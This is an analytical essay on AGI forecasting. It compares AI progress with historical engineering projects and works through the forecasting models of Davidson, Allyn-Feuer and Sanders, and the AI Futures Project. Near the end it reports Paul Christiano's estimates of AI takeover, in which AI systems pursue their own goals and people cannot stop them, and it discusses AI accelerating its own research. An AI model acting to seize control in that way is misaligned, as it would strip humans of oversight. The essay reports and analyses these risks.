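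The brain is an existence proof that a physical system weighing about 1.4 kilograms and using about 20 watts can do every cognitive task that people do. Some forecasters have also used it to predict when AI will match people, by estimating how much computing power would match the brain and when developers will have that much. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded, explains how the method has changed. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the number of operations the brain performs each second. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the amount of computing needed to train a brain, and counted better algorithms as extra computing power. The group says the approach has had a "surprisingly good track record", though Moravec postponed his predicted date by 30 years between 1988 and 1999.

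Developers can also point to measured abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long people took. Its best-known graph showed that the length of the tasks the leading models could complete doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because the growth is exponential, people can disagree a lot about how far the trend has to go without disagreeing much about the date. If one person thinks a model must be able to do a month of a person's work and another thinks it must do a year's, their thresholds differ by a factor of 12, but at this pace their dates differ by only about 14 months.

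The sharpest recent jump came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players must work out by playing. It tests the ability to learn something new on the spot, which sceptics of scaling have often said models lack. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that OpenAI's models were set up to use, and 70.3% on the standard setup.

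### Low error and useful abilities

The first evidence against a blueprint comes from the configuration test. A scaling law lets developers calculate a model's error, but not whether the model will have the abilities people want, such as proving a theorem or running a project.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small models almost entirely lacked and larger ones had, with little sign of gradual improvement in between. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of this suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests. Steady improvement can look sudden when a test gives credit only for fully correct answers. If each problem takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of the problems, one at 80% solves 11%, and one at 95% solves 60%.

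Schaeffer's argument is convincing about many of the tests and makes the leaps less mysterious, but they are still hard to predict. A developer would need to know the accuracy per step for an ability that no model has yet shown, and the error on ordinary text isn't enough to work it out. OpenAI had mixed results in predicting GPT-4's abilities. The company could forecast the share of a set of programming problems that the model would solve. But on a test that asked whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

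Designers of tokamak fusion reactors also extrapolate from a power law fitted to earlier machines, which gives a plasma's confinement time from the machine's size, current, magnetic field and heating. They can then put that time into Lawson's criterion to see whether the plasma should keep itself hot. AI developers have a scaling law but no equivalent of Lawson's criterion, because nobody knows what level of error, if any, corresponds to AGI. Estimates based on the brain and guesses about the required task length are attempts to supply one. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own model, which starts from METR's graph, needs a guess about the task length at which an AI could replace a company's whole coding staff.

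### Methods that developers found by trying them

Several of the methods behind today's models were found by experiment and not predicted by scaling laws. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. Its developers hadn't known that it could already reason this way.

Developers then learned to train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI released a model trained this way in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method the following January. DeepSeek's model improved its score on an American school mathematics competition from about 16% to 71% during training. It also began to write longer solutions and go back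 over its mistakes, although nobody had programmed it to do either. DeepSeek also reported that two methods had failed, one that rewarded each step of the reasoning separately and a search technique that had worked well for the board game Go.

This is much like the trial and error that Vincenti described in engineering. But once developers had the method, they could measure it, and OpenAI reported that its model's scores rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning. So AI developers have tended to find a method by experiment, which they can hardly plan, and then to measure how much it improves with more computing power, which they can plan well.

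Kokotajlo, writing for AI Futures Project, names two abilities that current methods may lack: continual learning, meaning that a model keeps learning from its work after training ends, and data efficiency. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would encounter about 220 million by the age of 20, while the 1.4 trillion tokens in the example above come to nearly 5,000 times as many words. The brain proves that much more efficient learning is possible but gives developers little help in achieving it, just as birds gave the Wrights little help with engines. Kokotajlo says he has otherwise been "very unimpressed" by the debate about the limits of current methods, since developers have overcome one supposed limit after another.

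### What Sutskever and Hassabis have said

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, worked on much of the early scaling. In a November 2025 podcast interview, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He argued that current models generalise far worse than people do, and that making them a hundred times larger would not transform them.

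Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, said in late 2025 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. In January 2026 he said Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). In February he told a summit in New Delhi that AI was still very good at some things and very poor at others, and that developers had to fix this before reaching AGI. By May he was talking more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He said that all the leading laboratories were focused on it and expected clear gains in research speed. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), which reported these remarks, added that systems were not yet improving on their own.

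Safe Superintelligence has moved in a similar direction. Sutskever, who became its chief executive in 2025, signed a joint statement on the automation of AI research. The statement, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes the leading companies as believing they "could be close to automating AI research" and calls the effect on the pace of progress hard to predict. This is compatible with the view that ideas are missing, because an automated researcher could help find them.

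Remarks like these are evidence that the design is incomplete, since the people who know it best think so, but they are much weaker evidence that the missing parts are far away. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". The builders of the hydrogen bomb also lacked a workable idea for years, but once they found one, they had a working device in 20 months.

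### How far away is the goal?

On the distance test, AI does worse than most of the historical cases. Everyone could tell whether an aeroplane had flown, but the definition of AGI remains unsettled. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) deliberately define it loosely, as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks", which some people would say has already arrived. A definition that demands virtually any cognitive task, at no greater cost than a person, sets a much higher bar. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median dates for two versions of the goal were 69 years apart. Even so, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind according to SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, still calls AGI the laboratory's long-term goal.

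Fisher and Severini conclude that arguments about AGI are mostly disagreements about how technology changes over time, and that technical knowledge can't settle them. They cite the historian Henry Adams, who in the early 1900s extended the doubling rate of coal extraction to progress in general, including thought, and predicted that by 2025 at the latest it would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Kurzweil's answer to failed predictions like this one is that each technology levels off but a successor takes over, so the overall curve keeps rising. Flight did move from piston engines to jets, but nobody in 1903 could have predicted when the jet engine would arrive.

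Their argument is most convincing about the end point, since no experiment can decide what "AGI" should mean, but it goes too far about everything before that. A sceptic and an enthusiast who disagreed in March 2026 about whether models could learn unfamiliar games had a factual dispute, and the November result largely settled it.

Measurement is also getting harder as models improve. Understanding AI reports that METR's estimate of the task length Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could manage ranged from 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too little above its level to establish an upper limit. With task length doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and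 more open-ended tasks.

On the new tasks, the models kept improving quickly where a program could check the answer but did less well where success depended on judgement, a gap the old graph had missed. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and programming, and is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as it is in choosing what to research next. Developers can therefore measure how far they have to go on checkable work, and that distance is shrinking fast, but they have no comparable measure for other work.

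### A search that AI helps to run

Perhaps AI doesn't need a blueprint. Bednorz and Müller had none when they discovered superconductivity in copper oxides, and they succeeded because samples were quick to make and test. AI researchers can also test ideas on small models, which takes little compute. They increasingly have AI write the code, run the trials and read the results, so advances in AI may speed up the search for further advances.

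*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, presents two views of the use of AI to develop AI. Some observers see the start of the feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in which machines design better machines. Others see an ordinary improvement in tools, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

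The amount of AI-written code doesn't settle it. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company itself says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if it didn't, research would not speed up eightfold, because coding is only part of the work:

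overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work unchanged + share speeded up ÷ its speed-up)

If coding took 40% of the time and became eight times faster, the whole process would run 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.5, times as fast. Making coding instant would raise this only to 1.7. The 40% is an illustration, but whatever the figure, further progress eventually depends on the other steps, which include choosing good experiments and waiting for them to run.

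Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. The share of code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. According to the news site Decrypt, Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational changes.

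Six weeks later Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress and faster releases. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that four Gemini 4 models were released between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

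Both accounts could be true, since AI can contribute a lot to each new model without the models improving any faster than before. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress. Google's safety rules require extra precautions for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, so the company has a reason to be slow to report such a speedup, while a chief executive talking to a financial newspaper has a reason to sound optimistic.

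The best evidence of a real speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

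The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. It rests mainly on tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the finding as confirmation of what the companies had been saying. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that the investigators found what they were hoping to find.

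AI is probably speeding up the parts of AI research that a program can check, at least at one leading company. It is less clear whether AI speeds up the search for missing ideas, and METR's failed test designs suggest that models were still poor at this in November. AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and learn from experiments, and treats it as the main factor in whether the feedback loop takes off.

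### AI beside the historical cases

The table compares AI with the eleven earlier cases. It shows each earlier case as it stood at a date before its first demonstration, except the fuel-cell car, which it shows in the year of the American plan. The last column shows whether anyone was ready to buy the result.

| Case | Effect known? | Configuration calculated? | Distance measured? | Cost of a trial | Smallest version that works | Money | Buyers |
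|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, 2026 | probably | for error only | for checkable tasks only | low for small models, very high at full size | unknown | very large | many, but revenue is below spending |
| Flight, 1901 | yes | no | partly | low | one-person aeroplane | shop profits | few |
| Atomic bomb, 1941 | yes | yes | mostly | very high | a new industry | almost unlimited | one government |
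| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | yes | no | no | very high | one bomb, using existing industry | ample | one government |
| Fusion power, 1955 | yes | no | yes | moderate, then very high | large machine | modest | weak demand |
| Fuel-cell car, 2004 | yes | yes | yes | moderate | one car | moderate | few, given the rivals |
| Copper oxides, 1983 | a guess | no | no | very low | a pellet | small | uncertain |
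| Field-effect transistor, 1939 | yes | no | no | low | a small device | company laboratory | telephone company |
| Laser, 1958 | yes | yes | yes | low | benchtop device | modest | military |
| Satellites, 1945 | yes | yes | yes | very high | orbital rocket | none at first | strong by the 1960s |
| Spaceflight, 1903 | yes | yes | yes | high | large rocket | almost none | none at first |
| Computer, 1834 | yes | nearly | partly | high | large machine | mostly spent on an earlier machine | disputed |

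AI developers have enormous resources but a design that covers only part of their goal, whereas Babbage, Tsiolkovsky and Clarke had good designs but lacked the means to build them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, about six times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, though some of that will pay for search and cloud services.

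Money helped the atomic bomb, which had several promising routes, much more than it helped the hydrogen bomb before its builders had a workable concept. If AGI needs only more computing power and better versions of current methods, the atomic bomb is the better guide to what money can do. If it needs a new idea, the hydrogen bomb is the better guide. An important difference is that AI researchers can run thousands of small trials while they look for that idea, whereas bomb designers in 1950 could run hardly any.

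Fusion in 1955 had a similar gap in its design, but AI companies can sell unfinished versions of their technology. A tokamak with a gain of 0.3 produces nothing that anyone will buy, while an AI model that falls well short of AGI can still write code and answer questions, so companies earn money from it and learn from its users. AI's funding therefore depends less on politicians' patience than fusion's did, but it isn't secure. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said in August 2026 that AI revenues "don't sustain the capital expenditures" and warned of a possible "air pocket", according to The Next Web. He described the spending as a bet on recursive self-improvement. If investors lose faith in that bet before it succeeds, AI could face cuts like those fusion suffered when oil became cheap.

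The laser and the Wrights' aeroplane seem to be encouraging precedents for AI because their builders, like AI developers, could run cheap trials and start from something that already worked. The Wrights could solve lift, thrust and control largely separately. That is harder for AI developers because all of a model's abilities share the same parameters, so training that improves one can weaken another. Both inventions could also be small, whereas nobody knows how small the first AGI could be. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that AGI could too, but current methods suggest that it would need a large data centre.

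Early versions of the field-effect transistor all failed for the same reason, which is a warning about relying on many competitors. The leading AI companies use broadly the same kind of neural network and training methods. They may not be pursuing many independent routes, so an obstacle that stopped one company could stop the rest.

The fuel-cell car, which met all three tests and still found few buyers, is relevant mainly to what happens after a first demonstration. It had to compete with battery-powered cars, much as AGI would have to compete with human workers. A system that could do any cognitive task but cost more to run than a person would be in much the same position as the Mirai.

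## What AI forecasts follow from these comparisons?

Someone who thinks AI resembles the atomic bomb should expect AGI much sooner than someone who thinks it resembles fusion power. In 2021 Tom Davidson published a formula that turns such comparisons into probabilities. The eleven past goals he examined had a median wait of 75 years. He gave AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. The same formula gives 6% to 45% for the ten years to 2036, depending on which past case we choose and when we start counting. Forecasters who extrapolate recent measurements of AI mostly expect faster progress than he did.

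### How the formula works

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort the field has received and that it has not produced AGI. To work out what this person should expect, he starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace asked how confident we could be of tomorrow's sunrise if we knew only that the sun had risen on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

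If each year of AI research is a trial, and all 64 trials up to 2020 failed, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson thinks this is much too high, because the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. He therefore makes four inputs adjustable:

- Trial: the unit of effort that might produce AGI. In the simplest version it is a calendar year.
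- First-trial probability: the chance that the first trial succeeds, written 1/X. Laplace's rule sets X at 2, and Davidson's central value is 300.
- Virtual successes: how many imaginary successes to add to the record, which determines how quickly failure lowers the estimate. If X is 100, a hundred failed years cut the yearly chance to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson prefers a number between a half and one.
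- Start date: the year from which failures count, usually 1956.

With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1 ÷ (X + n). For a longer period, we multiply the yearly chances of failure. In Davidson's central case these are 363/364, 364/365, 365/366 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so 16 years leave 363/379. The chance of success is the remaining 16/379, or 4.2%. For any period of m years:

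chance of success = m ÷ (X + n + m − 1)

### Choosing the first-trial probability

The result depends mostly on X. Setting X at 100 instead of 300 raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 8.9%, and setting it at 1,000 lowers the chance to 1.5%. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson uses four reference classes to choose a value, and he calls the argument from each fairly weak.

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
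|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | at least 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 | most |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1 in 100 | weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | least |

The ambitious technologies are the eleven goals, which had a median wait of 75 years. With one virtual success, the median wait is X − 1 years, so 75 years would suggest an X of about 76. Davidson's cautious value is 300, to allow for the failures missing from his list. It gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first hundred years of work on it.

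Two of the other classes set upper limits. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies at once, a high chance for each would mean several arriving every decade, which Davidson finds implausible. He also assumes that only two developments have ever transformed work and society as AGI might, and the chance of AGI can't exceed the chance that some development of this kind occurs. The figure for conjectures comes from AI Impacts' data on how long they stay open.

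### Counting researchers and computing power

This version counts every calendar year equally, whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore tries a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. He sets the odds so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. His preferred data suggest that AI research grew by about 11% a year, which gives about two and a half times as many trials each year and raises the forecast from 4% to 8%.

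In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far, so one doubling contains about 70 trials. This version gives 15%, partly because Davidson puts half the weight on a late start date, reasoning that AGI was out of reach until developers could afford as much computing power as a brain uses. He assumed that the most expensive training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion by 2036. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so developers passed the lower figure 13 years before 2036.

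Davidson gave each of the three versions 30% of the weight and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then moved weight away from any version under which AGI would very likely have arrived by 2020. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

The 8% is an estimate from 2021. Davidson also calculated that it would fall to 4.6% for someone who knew that AGI would not arrive by 2025.

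### The same formula with two different pasts

We can use the formula to see how much the forecast depends on the choice of comparison. If AI is a long search like those on Davidson's list, we can set X at 75, skip his correction for missing failures, and count from 1956. After 70 failed years, the chance of success in the ten years to 2036 is 10/154, or about 6%.

Now suppose that AI has had a blueprint since 2020, when researchers published the scaling laws, and that it resembles the atomic bomb, which came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. With X at 7 and six failed years, the chance is 10/22, or about 45%.

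The 45% depends on both changes, as the other combinations show.

| | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 75 | 6% | 11% |
| X = 7 | 12% | 45% |

The formula adds X and n, so the forecast is low if either is large. A 45% forecast requires assuming both that AI resembles the fastest of the big historical projects and that the 64 years before 2020 provide no evidence. Neither assumption seems safe, because AI has only a partial blueprint and the bomb had almost unlimited money.

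The eleven technologies compared earlier suggest less extreme figures. AGI has to cost no more than a person, so the closest match is the rate at which those technologies reached practical use, which was 3.1 arrivals per 100 years of waiting with a blueprint and 0.5 without one. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of AGI arriving within ten years would be about 27% with a blueprint and 5% without. Both figures are probably too high, because the list consists mainly of technologies that worked.

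### Objections to the formula

A commenter on Davidson's forum post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, suspected him of counting the failure to build AGI twice. Davidson lowers the first-trial probability because AGI is highly ambitious, then lowers the forecast again because 64 years have passed without it. But perhaps we know that AGI is ambitious only because nobody has built it.

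Davidson replied that people could have called AGI highly ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour. He had also struggled to find any reference class that supported a first-trial probability above 1 in 50. He accepted, though, that knowing about the failures might have made his range too conservative.

He also pointed out that starting with more optimism can produce a lower forecast. Suppose we put 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that 64 years of failure are strong evidence against it. The probability that AGI is impossible rises above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If we instead start with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

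A simpler objection is that someone else would have chosen different reference classes. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) says the choice makes a very big difference to the final numbers. Davidson agrees that the choice is subjective and that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. He argues that several weak arguments together can still rule out extreme values. That is fair, but it supports his range of 1% to 18% much better than his figure of 8%.

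Critics also object that the yearly odds can't have been constant, since AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tested this by modelling AGI as several independent parts that researchers must all complete. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, and the forecast chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred. The change is small because the model doesn't specify how many parts are already complete, so only one may remain.

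The forecast drops sharply if we know that several parts are missing. Under Laplace's rule, one missing part gives a 20% chance by 2036, two give 4% and three give 0.8%. But the calculation assumes that success with one part is no evidence about the others. Even if researchers had completed 997 parts out of 1,000, the model would treat the last three as no easier than before.

### Ten steps multiplied together

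Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a similar approach in 2023, when Sanders was working at OpenAI. They estimated the chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work by 2043, at scale and at or below the cost of human labor. They listed ten necessary steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Their estimate | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | large gains, but judgement is still weak |
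| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | partly achieved where a program can check the answers |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | low for work that models can already do |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | unsettled, and unnecessary for purely mental work |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% | chip output is growing fast |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | not derailed so far |
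| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | not derailed so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | not derailed so far |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | not derailed so far |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | not derailed so far |

The product of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probabilities is 0.4%, and the lowest of them, for running costs, has the most influence. They estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and they think AGI would probably need a rate within a factor of 10,000 of that. They also expect computers to become at most about a hundred times more efficient in 15 years. But a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, the bottom of their range, and it can run a large language model for many users at once. Some skilled work therefore needs much less computing power than their estimate for the brain suggests. This doesn't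 show how much the remaining work will need.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The multiplication is valid if every step is necessary and each estimate takes full account of the earlier successes, but people find it hard to adjust their estimates this way. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by dividing the contest into six stages and multiplying a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be higher.

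In the same way, a world that had found the algorithms for AGI could use AI to design better chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for such links, and they did raise their estimate for chip production, but they doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress much.

Small changes to the steps also compound quickly. If we drop the step about robots and raise the other four technical estimates to 80%, 70%, 50% and 80%, the product is about 8%, twenty times the original figure. These values are only illustrative, but progress since 2023 makes them easier to defend. Only three of the forecast's twenty years have passed, which is too few to confirm or refute its estimates for the five derailments.

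### Forecasts from current trends

The AI Futures Project extrapolates from measurements of AI and does not consider how long past inventions took. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, which it defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An Automated Coder would be well short of AGI, but it would probably speed up the remaining research.

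In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder must handle, from three years of a person's work to one. At his new doubling rate, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

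The group's next update added a method that starts from how much AI already speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If AI instead made programmers 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range that METR measured in a study, the growth would take about 33 months, only a year longer.

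A third method used AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as some reason for confidence, but it is fairly weak support because all three methods extend the same period of rapid growth and the forecasters chose the inputs themselves. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. One member thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

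The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, without governments slowing it down. The American fusion planners of 1976 similarly assumed they would get enough money, but Congress didn't provide it. Even so, forecasters with a blueprint were wrong by a factor of about three or less in the earlier cases. If Kokotajlo's two-year wait from April 2026 turned out to be three times as long, the Automated Coder would still arrive by about the end of 2032.

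Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, is more worried. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world and people could not stop them. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

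*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for an actual takeover in that year. Together the two numbers imply that he thinks such a system would take over roughly three times in ten. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a chance of nearly 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps.

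A takeover requires AI capable of one, so Christiano must think such AI is at least as likely as a takeover. His forecast is therefore far above Davidson's. He wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets from theft, so he isn't trying to attract investors. But his forecast is a judgement, and he gives no calculation that others can check. Häggström (2026) notes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano stresses how uncertain the timing is.

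| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2021 | AGI by 2036 | 8% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | AI does nearly all valuable work by 2043 | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | median mid-2030 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI able to overthrow the government within a year, with no slowdown | about 33% |

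### When new evidence should outweigh the past

Davidson deliberately left out how good AI systems were and how fast they were improving, and he advised anyone with reliable evidence of that kind to rely less on his figures. He says his formula is not much use when we can measure both how far we have come and how fast we are progressing, as engineers can with the number of transistors on a chip. It also adds little when a goal has clear precursors. For example, we can rule out a large city on Mars next year without it.

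Bayes' theorem shows how strong the new evidence has to be:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if AGI arrives by 2036 ÷ chance of seeing it if AGI does not)

Davidson's 8% means odds of 8 to 92, so raising it to 50% would require evidence 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Evidence 10 times as likely would raise his 8% to 47% and the search case's 6% to 41%. We can't update the 45% case this way, because starting the count in 2020 already relies on some of the same evidence.

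It is hard to say whether the true ratio is as high as 10. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 would be surprising if AGI were many decades away. But a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and AGI did not follow soon after, so success on one test is modest evidence. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace of improvement is stronger evidence, because faster research should help with whatever problems remain. These results also overlap, so we can't multiply their ratios as if they were independent.

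Direct measurements that covered only part of what had to work have misled people, including the fusion planners of 1976. By early 1903, the Wrights' calculations and glider tests covered nearly everything a working airplane needed, so anyone who had seen them would have been right to disregard a century of failed flying machines.

Developers can measure progress on coding much better than progress on judgement, so a 75-year median from other fields should have little influence on forecasts of an Automated Coder but still deserves some weight for AGI. Forecasts for AGI should therefore be later and less certain than those for the coder. Even so, Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 now looks too low. A chance of about 50% would be defensible, but only for someone who thinks the recent evidence is about ten times more likely if AGI is close than if it is not.
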